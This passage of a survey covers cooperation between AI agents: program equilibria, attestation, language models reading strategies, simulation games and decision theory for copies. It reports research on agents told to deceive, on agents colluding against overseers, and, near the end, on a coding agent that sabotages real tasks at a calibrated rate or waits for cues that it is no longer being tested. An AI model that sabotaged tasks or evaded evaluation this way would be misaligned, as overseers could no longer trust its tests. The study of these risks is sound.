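Alice could also publish one program and run another. If she publishes DupocBot but runs a program that always defects, and Bob's program cooperates because of the published text, she gets 3 and he gets 0. Bob can foresee this, so he ignores what she publishes, and both end up with 1. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. Then, if players don't randomise over programs, the only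 outcomes programs can sustain are equilibria of the original game. The only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

### Ways to check

Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this kind of swap. A processor with this feature computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published code. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that can do this. The method fails if someone steals the key, as researchers did in 2018 with Foreshadow, an attack on Intel processors. It also covers only what goes into the fingerprint, so if that includes the weights but not the prompt, Alice can still change her agent's instructions. And even if Bob knows exactly which network is running, he can't tell from that alone what it will do.

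Bob could learn more by testing Alice's agent on sample situations, which doesn't require access to its weights. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that the agent could behave differently on any input that wasn't tested. Testing deters cheating only if the agent can't distinguish a test from the real interaction, and AI systems can sometimes tell that someone is evaluating them.

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a network, might eventually let Bob look directly for an intention to defect. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help agents reason about one another, but they list this as future work. Current methods give only partial and uncertain accounts of large models, which fall far short of the proof DupocBot needs.

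Another approach is to have the model write a short program that plays on its own, so others can read the program instead of the model's weights. The program also has no prompt to change. This suits narrow decisions such as bids and prices better than open-ended work.

Lin and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model read the other player's program, wrote a reply, and revised it using error messages and scores from trial games. In three small coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. One of these games was risky because both players got 11 if they both chose the best option, but lost 30 if one chose it and the other chose the second-best. Results were unstable in a grid world where two agents had to collect food together. Both players wanted the same thing in all these games, so neither had a reason to mislead the other.

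### Language models that write and read strategies

Before language models, programs had a poor record of analysing each other. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read such programs better. They asked models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines, would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check that the models weren't relying on helpful names, they also removed class names and comments, and then scrambled every name in the code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

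| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The models did worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably do better overall, but even a model that sometimes misreads code can give the other player a reason to cooperate. Suppose Alice's agent predicts Bob's action from his code, copies the prediction, and is wrong with probability e. Bob gets 2(1 − e) on average if he cooperates and 1 + 2e if he defects, so cooperating is better whenever e is below 1/4. With an error rate of one in eight, close to o4-mini's, he averages 1.75 by cooperating and 1.25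 by defecting.

This calculation assumes that Bob can't make his program unusually hard to read. The test programs were not designed to fool a reader. The models also only had to predict behaviour against one simple opponent, which is easier than predicting how a program will treat an opponent whose code it can also read.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. At each of a match's ten stages, both agents wrote a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs then played a game. Each agent could see its opponent's program from the previous stage, and the programs could read each other's current code while playing. One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and gain a point for any coin they collect, but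 if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third group could deceive the opponent where it helped. A separate model, GPT-4o, classified the agents' programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit the opponent most often, and were the only group that often wrote programs meant to mislead.

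The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Agents of every type generally scored best against cooperative ones, but exploited them only moderately. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and to hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The program it wrote contained neither, perhaps because the coding instructions forbade comments. The prediction step was visible in the code, under bland names such as "score_after".

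Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which higher-scoring types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. Because the deceptive agents were instructed to deceive, the experiment doesn't show how often agents would deceive on their own.

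The programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, settling on variants of tit for tat. The agents still adapted to each other between stages, and GPT-4o judged only 9.9 per cent of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. Ordinary repeated play therefore explains much of the result, and the experiment provides less evidence about single encounters, where code reading matters most.

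A smaller test addressed CliqueBot's fragility. Two DeepSeek-V3 agents each independently wrote a program that would cooperate with similar code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions suggested crude methods, such as counting how often "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the opponent's code. No hostile programmer took part, and one could easily exploit such a check.

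### Strategies written in plain English

Glass argues that code is unnecessary once a language model is interpreting it. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's document and either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decides what the dictator's document implies in each case. Each of nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

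An amount v is worth ln(1 + v) to a player, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Taking everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator, while sharing gives each player 3.43. The dictator therefore gives up 0.68 by sharing, and the recipient gains about five times as much.

| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
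| **Cooperation coalition** | If the recipient is cooperative, but not with everyone | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | If the recipient returns cooperation | 56.30 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | If the recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| **Universalizability** | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 |
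| **Intelligence** | If the recipient's choices depend on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | Always | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Never | 40.43 |

For each of the bottom six strategies, some other strategy does at least as well against all nine and better against at least one. The top three all share conditionally, but two of them, the coalition and Chivalry, still fight each other. The coalition takes from Generous for rewarding exploiters, and Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from Generous. Two strategies can therefore both favour cooperation and still fail to cooperate because they disagree about how to treat a third party.

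When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are equally consistent with its rule. Löb's theorem settles the matching question for DupocBot, but here the model settled it by reasoning that the strategy was "cooperative in nature". Glass considers this a fair reading of the author's intent, but it makes cooperation depend on who interprets the document. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases. The disagreements were all about borderline classifications, such as whether a strategy rewards exploiters. A misreading that loses a strategy a share lowers its payoff by 3.43, while wrongly sharing lowers it by only 0.68.

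The results depend on each extra unit being worth less than the last. If value rose in proportion to the amount, sharing would create no surplus and cooperation would lose its advantage. The game also assumes away verification, because the model applies each document exactly as written, so no player can publish Mirror and then act like Selfish. Glass notes that outside the game, verification would mean investigating a system that may be trying to look good to investigators.

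### Cooperating on partial information

In practice, an agent is likely to have only partial evidence about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial transparency by giving each program a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be running.

For each possible opponent, their version of DupocBot looks for a proof that it would cooperate if it knew for certain whom it was facing. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents for which it finds one, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose it believes there is a 70 per cent chance that the opponent is another DupocBot and a 30 per cent chance that it always defects. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 but defects if its caution is 0.8. Unlike the original DupocBot, it can be wrong, and a defector can exploit it.

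The researchers used the same eight-program library and payoffs as in their study of full transparency. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the evidence removes, from 0 for useless evidence to 1 for certain identification. The evidence tended to make it hard to tell apart programs that behave alike in one set of experiments, and programs with similar code in the other. For each level of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

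| Caution | Evidence about behaviour | Evidence about code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1.0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three programs, and a transparency of 0.14 leaves about as much as a choice among six. Fairly vague evidence can therefore support cooperation, as long as the programs don't require certainty.

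Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the researchers also simulated populations in which more successful programs spread. The same thresholds appeared, with every population reaching full cooperation at or above the threshold and none below it. For example, with a caution of 0.8 and evidence about behaviour, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Duclaux and colleagues see the cooperation as a possible danger, because the agents could be colluding against their overseers.

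The sharp thresholds depend partly on an assumption the researchers made to handle the unsolved problem about proof lengths, which is that the proofs don't fit within the programs' search limits. If the proofs do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cautious programs may also cooperate at some low levels of transparency and stop cooperating at levels in between. More importantly, every program in the model has a list of the eight candidates, whereas someone building an agent to deceive others would try to write a program that isn't on the list.

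### What disclosure costs

The players in these experiments have no private information to protect, since everyone knows the payoffs and a program contains only a strategy. But a deployed agent may know its principal's medical history, a company's costs or the most a buyer will pay. If a seller's agent can read that the buyer will pay up to 100 dollars, it can ask for 99 and refuse to go lower. Lin and colleagues defend full disclosure only in two settings, neither of which covers buyers and sellers: fully cooperative ones, where nobody gains by deceiving, and zero-sum games where a developer runs both sides to find the equilibrium.

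Openness can also expose weaknesses that the principal doesn't know about. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins if they match while Bob wins if they don't. If Alice's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 9, her equilibrium strategy is still to choose each side half the time, because any other mix would let Bob gain by favouring one side. If the larger prize leads her to choose heads 70 per cent of the time, Bob can win 70 per cent of the time by always choosing tails.

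*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that language models adjust their choices to their own payoffs in such games, much as human subjects did in an earlier experiment. People who delegate to the same model may therefore share a bias, and an opponent who learns it from one agent could use it against others. Publishing the agent's code, or even the name of its model, could let the opponent identify the bias without first studying an agent's play.

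Attested hardware could protect some secrets by letting two programs read each other inside a sealed processor that releases only their actions, so neither principal sees the other's code. But the seller's program could still read the buyer's limit and ask for 99 dollars. The buyer would do better to reveal only the part of the agent that determines whether it keeps its promises. The thresholds that Duclaux and colleagues found suggest that a partial view can be enough for cooperation, but players in their model cannot choose which part to show.

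## What changes when one agent can simulate another?

Alice doesn't have to understand the code of Bob's agent if she can run a copy of the agent and watch what it does. The ε-grounded program also relies on simulation, but in that setting each program runs the other for free. Simulation may instead be one-sided and costly, because Alice needs a copy of the agent, computing power and a realistic test environment. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn the other's action before choosing their own.

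### Paying to look first

In the main example, Alice considers letting an AI agent from Bob's company manage her savings. The agent could invest the money and split the profit with her, or it could pretend to malfunction and steal everything. In simplified payoffs, Alice and Bob each get 1 if she trusts the agent and it splits the profit. If it steals her savings, she gets −1 and Bob gets 2. If she declines, both get 0.

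Whenever Alice trusts the agent, Bob gains by having it betray her. She expects this, so she walks away. If she can simulate the agent first, which lowers her payoff by some c below 1/2, she can trust the real agent when the copy rewards her and walk away when it betrays her.

| | Bob's agent rewards | Bob's agent betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts without looking** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
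| **Alice simulates first** | 1 − c, 1 | −c, 0 |

In equilibrium, Alice can't simulate Bob's agent every time. If she did, the agent would always reward her, and she could save c by trusting it without simulating it. But if she never simulated it, the agent would betray her. Cooperation therefore requires both players to be somewhat unpredictable.

Let b be the probability that Bob's agent betrays. Alice gets (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b on average if she trusts without simulating, and (1 − b) − c if she simulates. She is willing to mix the two only if these are equal, which requires b = c. Let s be the probability that she simulates. Bob gets 1 from rewarding her whether or not she simulates. If he betrays her, he gets 2 if she doesn't simulate and 0 if she does, for an average of 2(1 − s). His payoffs from rewarding and betraying are equal when s = 1/2.

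Bob's agent betrays Alice with probability c, and Alice simulates it half the time. Alice averages 1 − 2c and Bob averages 1, whereas each would average 0 without simulation. If c is 0.1, the agent tries to betray her one time in ten, she catches half of these attempts, and she averages 0.8.

Lowering the cost of simulation makes Bob more honest but leaves Alice's simulation rate at 1/2, because that rate depends only on Bob's payoffs. Bob gets 1 at any cost below 1/2, so he has a reason to bring the cost of simulating his agent below 1/2, but no reason to lower it further.

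Simulation adds a good equilibrium to this game, but walking away is still an equilibrium if simulating has any positive cost. If Bob's agent always betrays, Alice gains nothing by paying to confirm it.

### Games where simulation helps, and games where it hurts

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. They define these as games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could openly commit to an action in advance. Except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, simulation that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every original one.

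In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. If Alice wins by guessing a number that Bob has picked, Bob would prefer that simulation take too many resources for her to use it.

The ability to simulate another agent can hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and optional. In the following game, Alice chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right.

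| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so without simulation he goes left and she goes down, which gives her 2 and him 1. But if Bob expects Alice to simulate him, he in effect moves first. He can go right, and her best reply is then to go up, which gives him 2 and her only 1.

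Simulation can even leave both players worse off. Suppose Alice proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100, and Bob would keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. Without simulation, Alice won't try to steal Bob's money because she would almost certainly guess the password wrong and go to jail, so the business goes ahead. If she can easily simulate his choice of password, she can steal the money. Bob foresees this and turns the proposal down.

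Simulation also affects how hard it is to find a game's equilibria. As Conitzer and Oesterheld note, finding the best equilibrium of a two-player game is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists expect no efficient method to work in every case. But the problem becomes easy if simulation takes few resources and the payoffs have no ties or other special patterns. Kovařík and colleagues show that each player then uses only one or two actions in every equilibrium, and that a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. If the payoffs do have such patterns, games with simulation can be as hard to solve as any others. It can also be hard to determine whether simulation would help at all.

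### Agents that can flip a coin

The password trick works because Alice learns exactly what Bob's agent will do, including the result of any random choice. But the agent could use a source of randomness that she can't copy. If she then simulated an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors at random, she would learn only that each move has a one-third chance.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show that unpredictable randomisation destroys the benefit of simulation in the trust game. Suppose Bob sends an agent that rewards trust 99 per cent of the time. Alice will still trust it if she simulates it, so Bob can lower the rate further. He can go as low as 50 per cent. Trusting then gives Alice an average of 0, no worse than walking away, and gives Bob 1.5. But at that rate Alice can never gain as much from simulating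 as it costs her, so she stops, and the only equilibrium left is the original one where she walks away. The researchers prove that simulation fails for the same reason in every game where the simulated agent sees the other player's move before acting.

Simulation can still help if Alice has a safer alternative to full trust. In one example, she can register her business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks without the agent knowing. This lowers the profit but also limits how much the agent can steal.

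| | Bob's agent rewards | Bob's agent betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Bob's agent rewards trust less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice does better with partial trust than with full trust. If she switched at that point, Bob's average would fall from about 29,000 dollars to 12,000, so he has a reason not to go below 88 per cent. In equilibrium, he usually sends the 88 per cent agent but occasionally sends one that always betrays. Alice sometimes simulates the agent, then either trusts it fully or walks away. Otherwise, she trusts it partially without simulating. If simulation costs 2,000 dollars, Bob sends the agent that always betrays 8 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates 31 per cent of the time. She averages about 3,400 dollars and he averages about 17,200.

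Simulation can also help in some games where the players must both coordinate on a joint project and trust each other to carry it out. If Bob's agent generates the password at random, simulating the agent doesn't reveal it, so the joint business can go ahead. So in some games, learning only the odds of each action creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, while learning the exact action does not. Determining whether simulation creates such an equilibrium is again NP-hard in general.

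### Simulations inside simulations

So far only Alice could simulate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead considers agents that jointly watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act, and assumes that these agents care only about what happens in the real world.

A single simulation does not lead agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a device runs copies of the two agents against each other and shows the result to the real agents. Agents that see a result know that they are real and that nobody will respond to their move, so they defect.

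The researchers therefore let the simulated agents use the device too. Whenever a pair of agents is about to act, the device first simulates the whole situation with probability p. Otherwise, the pair must act at once. The simulated pair faces the same rule, so simulations can be nested until one pair has to act without a simulation. That innermost pair acts first, then the next pair watches and acts, and so on outward to the real pair. An agent that has watched five simulations knows there were five below it, but not whether it is being simulated itself.

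This is like a repeated game. The innermost simulation is the first round and the real interaction is the last. Only the last round's payoff counts, but the players don't know which round is the last. The probability that the real agents act after watching k simulations is pᵏ(1 − p). In an ordinary repeated game where each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the round that follows k earlier ones has a share γᵏ(1 − γ) of the total weight. If p equals γ, the same strategies therefore have the same expected payoffs in both games.

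Grim trigger illustrates the equivalence. Suppose an agent has seen only cooperation and considers defecting. With probability 1 − p it is real, and defecting gains it 1. With probability p it is in a simulation that someone is watching, and its defection leads every later pair to defect, including the real one, which costs it 1. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p is 1/2 or more, the same threshold as for γ in the repeated game.

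The folk theorem also carries over, for any number of players. So do its unfair equilibria, such as one where Alice must accept Bob's defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to improve outcomes in practice, because delegating to an agent that the device can run is voluntary, and players would do it only if they expected to gain. Deals could still be very unequal, as long as everyone gets slightly more than they would from mutual defection.

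A fixed limit on the number of simulations undermines cooperation in the same way as a known last round in a repeated game. Agents that have watched the maximum number of simulations know they are real, so they defect. Agents that have watched one fewer expect this and defect too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first simulation.

The equivalence also requires simulations that look exactly like reality. This is easy in simple cases. For example, Alice and Bob could each authorise a trusted third party to donate up to 100,000 dollars on their behalf, and submit a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs the amount to donate. The third party would run the nested simulations, and the programs could not tell from their input which run was real. But if the agents had to make the donations from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need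 a convincing copy of each bank's systems.

### Which copy am I?

An agent that another agent can simulate may know exactly how the simulations work and still not know whether it is the real agent or a simulated copy. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place in the world self-locating beliefs. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that these beliefs matter for AI agents generally, because people can copy an agent, wipe its memory or design it to forget its past.

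The best-known puzzle on the subject is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) introduced to the philosophical debate in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

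Halfers answer 1/2. Beauty knew the coin was fair, she always knew she would wake up, and she has learned nothing new.

Thirders answer 1/3. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga also gives an argument for a single experiment. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday are equally likely. The researchers could also wait until after Monday's waking to toss the coin, since they wake her on Monday either way. If she learned that it was Monday, she should therefore give heads a probability of 1/2, so heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday are equally likely too. All three cases are then equally likely, and only one of them is heads.

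Game theorists study such forgetting as imperfect recall, in which an agent loses information it once held (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Imperfect-Recall Games*). Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of a car whose AI takes over in emergencies and keeps no record of them. Half of drivers are good and cause one emergency, and half are bad and cause two. When the AI wakes up, its estimate of the chance that its driver is good may affect when it hands back control. Halfers put that chance at 1/2, and thirders put it at 1/3.

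Which belief leads to better bets depends partly on how Beauty makes decisions, so betting results alone can't settle the matter. Under causal decision theory, she weighs only what her present choice causes, while under evidential decision theory she also treats the choice as evidence of what she does on the other day.

Suppose someone offers Beauty the same bet every time she wakes. She wins 3 if the coin landed heads and loses 2 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she wins 3 on heads or loses 4 over the two wakings on tails, for an average of −1/2, so she should decline. If heads pays 5 instead, the average is +1/2 and she should accept. The table shows how much each kind of reasoner expects to gain by accepting.

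| | Heads pays 3 | Heads pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal thirder** | −1/3, declines | +1/3, accepts |
| **Evidential halfer** | −1/2, declines | +1/2, accepts |
| **Causal halfer** | +1/2, wrongly accepts | +3/2, accepts |
| **Evidential thirder** | −5/3, declines | −1, wrongly declines |

The causal thirder accounts for the second waking by giving tails more probability, and the evidential halfer accounts for it by counting the loss twice. The evidential thirder makes both adjustments, and the causal halfer makes neither. Conitzer and Oesterheld therefore conclude that, roughly, thirders should use causal decision theory and halfers should use evidential decision theory.

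Researchers have qualified this result. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that causal thirders always maximise their expected winnings in additive problems, where each choice contributes separately to the total, and that causal halfers sometimes don't. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs bets that exploit evidential reasoners, whether they are halfers or thirders. These bets work only if Beauty also treats her choice as evidence of what she would do with different but symmetric information. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) finds that if Beauty instead bets to make her wealth grow as fast as possible, her bets stay consistent before and during the experiment.

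In the trust game, Bob's agent faces almost exactly the Sleeping Beauty problem, because Alice simulates it half the time in equilibrium. If she does, the agent chooses twice, once as a copy and once for real. Otherwise it chooses once. A halfer puts the probability of no simulation at 1/2, and a thirder puts it at 1/3. Betrayal yields 2 if there is no simulation and 0 if there is one and the copy betrays too, so an evidential halfer values betrayal at 1, as Bob does, while an evidential thirder values it at 2/3. If Alice simulated only 40 per cent of the time, Bob would get 1.2 from betraying her and 1 from rewarding her, but an evidential thirder would value betrayal at 6/7 and so would still reward her.

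The trust game isn't additive, so a causal thirder, which treats the choice in the other run as fixed, also has trouble. If it expects the other run to reward Alice, it prefers to betray her, because in two of the three equally likely cases it is real and she trusts it. If it expects the other run to betray her, it prefers to reward her, because it might be the copy and could win her trust for the real agent to exploit. It therefore prefers the opposite of whatever the other run chooses, but a deterministic program makes the same choice in both runs when they receive the same input.

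Designers can avoid these disputes by ensuring that an agent never faces the same decision twice with the same information. Recursive joint simulation does this because each pair of agents has watched a different number of simulations by the time it acts. Kovarik and colleagues show that an agent should then assign probability pⁿ(1 − p) to being n levels below reality, and that thirders and most halfers agree on this. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) finds that causal and evidential reasoning also coincide in such cases for a single player.

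### Using simulation to inspect agents

An agent's uncertainty about whether it is real could also help regulators. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a profitable trading strategy that harms the market and is hard to detect in real trading. A regulator could put copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange, where the strategy is easier to spot, and charge real fines to the owners of any agents that use it. If an agent faces one simulated session for every nine real ones and can't tell them apart, a strategy that gains $1,000 per real session isn't worth using once the fine exceeds $9,000.

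Simulation works only as long as the simulated agent can't recognise it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models a company that gives a coding agent 1,000 tests, releases it if it passes them all, and then uses it for 10,000 tasks. Suppose the agent wants to sabotage real tasks, gains nothing from honest work, and can't distinguish tests from real tasks. Its best plan is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if released it sabotages about ten tasks. If it can always recognise a test, it passes every one and then sabotages all 10,000 tasks.

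If even a few real tasks contain a clue that could never appear in a test, the agent's best plan may be to behave well until it sees one. An agent that follows this plan passes every test the company runs.

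## Is it rational to cooperate with a copy of yourself?

When Alice simulates Bob's agent, the copy and the original both serve Bob. But Alice and Bob could also each deploy a copy of the same agent, and the two copies could play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose they can't communicate or simulate each other, but each knows that the other runs the same program on the same information. Both will make the same decision.

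Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, which seems to favour cooperating. But neither copy can affect the other's choice, and whatever the other chooses, a copy gets 1 more by defecting. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1960s and still disagree.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969) started the debate in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* with a puzzle from the physicist William Newcomb. A being offers you $1,000, along with a closed box that you will receive whether or not you take the money. As far as you know, the being has never wrongly predicted anyone's choice. It put a million dollars in the box if it predicted that you would turn down the $1,000, and otherwise left the box empty. People who turn down the $1,000 almost always get the million, and people who take it almost never do. But the million is already in the box or it isn't,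 and taking the $1,000 can't change that.

Nozick also described a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take 1,000 dollars, and each receives a million if the other doesn't take the 1,000. One way to predict whether Alice will take the money is to watch what a replica of her does in the same position. If Bob is enough like Alice, he is such a replica. Whether she receives the million then depends on a process that could predict her choice, as in Newcomb's problem, and the same is true for Bob.

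### The case for defecting

Lewis thought it rational to defect even if the players are so alike that they are certain to make the same choice. He reasoned as causal decision theory does, judging an act only by what it causes. Let q be the probability that the other copy cooperates. Since Alice's agent can't influence the other copy, q is the same whatever her agent does. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so defecting is worth 1 more whatever q is.

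If Alice could see what Bob's copy had chosen but couldn't tell her own agent, she would want her agent to defect whatever she saw. It is hard to explain why the agent should cooperate just because nobody has looked.

Causal theorists also describe cases where treating a choice as evidence seems to lead to the wrong decision. Suppose smoking were harmless, and smokers got cancer more often only because a gene caused both cancer and a taste for smoking. Quitting would then be evidence that you lack the gene, but it wouldn't change whether you have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry summarizes the causal view as the pursuit of good outcomes, not merely signs of them.

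Copies that follow causal decision theory's advice to defect get 1 each, while copies that cooperate get 2 each. Causal theorists reply that this comparison is unfair. They argue that an agent whose copy cooperates was lucky in its opponent and would have got 3 instead of 2 by defecting, while an agent whose copy defects could not have got more than 1.

### The case for cooperating

In evidential decision theory, an act's value also depends on what the act is evidence of, so the calculation uses two probabilities instead of the single probability q: the probability that the other copy cooperates if Alice's agent cooperates, and the probability that it cooperates if her agent defects. For exact copies, these are 1 and 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

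Two copies of a deterministic program given the same input make the same choice, so neither can get the table's payoff of 3 for defecting while the other cooperates. An agent that knows it is playing such a copy knows that defecting won't get it 3.

Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two halves, where his double in the other half does whatever he does. To kill a bird in the other half, he only has to throw a stone at one in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and argues that it is as good as true causation for getting things done.

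Hofstadter (1985), a cognitive scientist, extended the argument from doubles to anyone who reasons well. Two schoolchildren who never communicate will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Hofstadter argues that if reasoning correctly also leads to a single answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, all rational players will reach it. They will therefore all cooperate or all defect, and since each prefers that all cooperate, each should cooperate. He calls players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

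In 1983 Hofstadter tested superrationality on twenty people he knew. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. Everyone would get 57 dollars if all cooperated and 19 dollars if all defected. Fourteen defected and got 43 dollars each, while the six cooperators got 15 each. The result dismayed Hofstadter, but it is weak evidence about copies, because the players had no good reason to expect the others to choose as they did. At least two of the cooperators also had reasons unrelated to superrationality, such as not wanting to go on record as a defector.

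A causal decision theorist can accept much of Hofstadter's argument, and perhaps even that all rational players reach the same answer, but hold that the answer is to defect. They disagree with Hofstadter about whether players who know they will choose alike should compare only the outcomes in which they all make the same choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory to keep the evidential answer for copies without having to give up smoking in the gene example. The theory treats an agent's choice as the output of a computation that a copy also runs. Under the theory, the agent should choose the output that would have the best results everywhere the computation runs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the dilemma, which *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces, the twins decide in separate rooms but know that they reason in the same way. A functional agent cooperates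 with its twin. It would also keep smoking, because a gene does not run the agent's computation. The theory is harder to apply to near-copies because there is no agreed test for whether two different programs run the same computation.

### How alike is enough?

Now suppose that Bob's agent matches the choice of Alice's agent with probability p, whichever choice that is. If her agent cooperates, it gets 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2p. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability p and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2p. Cooperating has the higher evidential value when

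2p > 3 − 2p, or p > 3/4.

At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. At p = 0.6, these values are reversed, so evidential and causal reasoners agree that the agent should defect.

Lewis's general formula for this threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is what a player gains by defecting divided by what the other player's cooperation is worth to them. Here r is 1/2, which gives 3/4. In Lewis's own example, r is a thousandth, so even a poor replica could be good enough, because the players need to match only a little more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

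In Lewis's formula, p is the average of two rates: how often Bob's agent cooperates when Alice's cooperates, and how often it defects when hers defects. This average can differ from how often the agents agree overall. Suppose each cooperates 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other. They agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of cases, which is above 3/4. But her agent's choice is no evidence about his, because his is just as likely to cooperate when hers defects. It matches 90 per cent of her agent's cooperations and only 10 per cent of its defections, so p is 50 per cent. A high rate of agreement on test questions could mislead in the same way if nearly every agent gives the same answers.

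### When similar agents change course together

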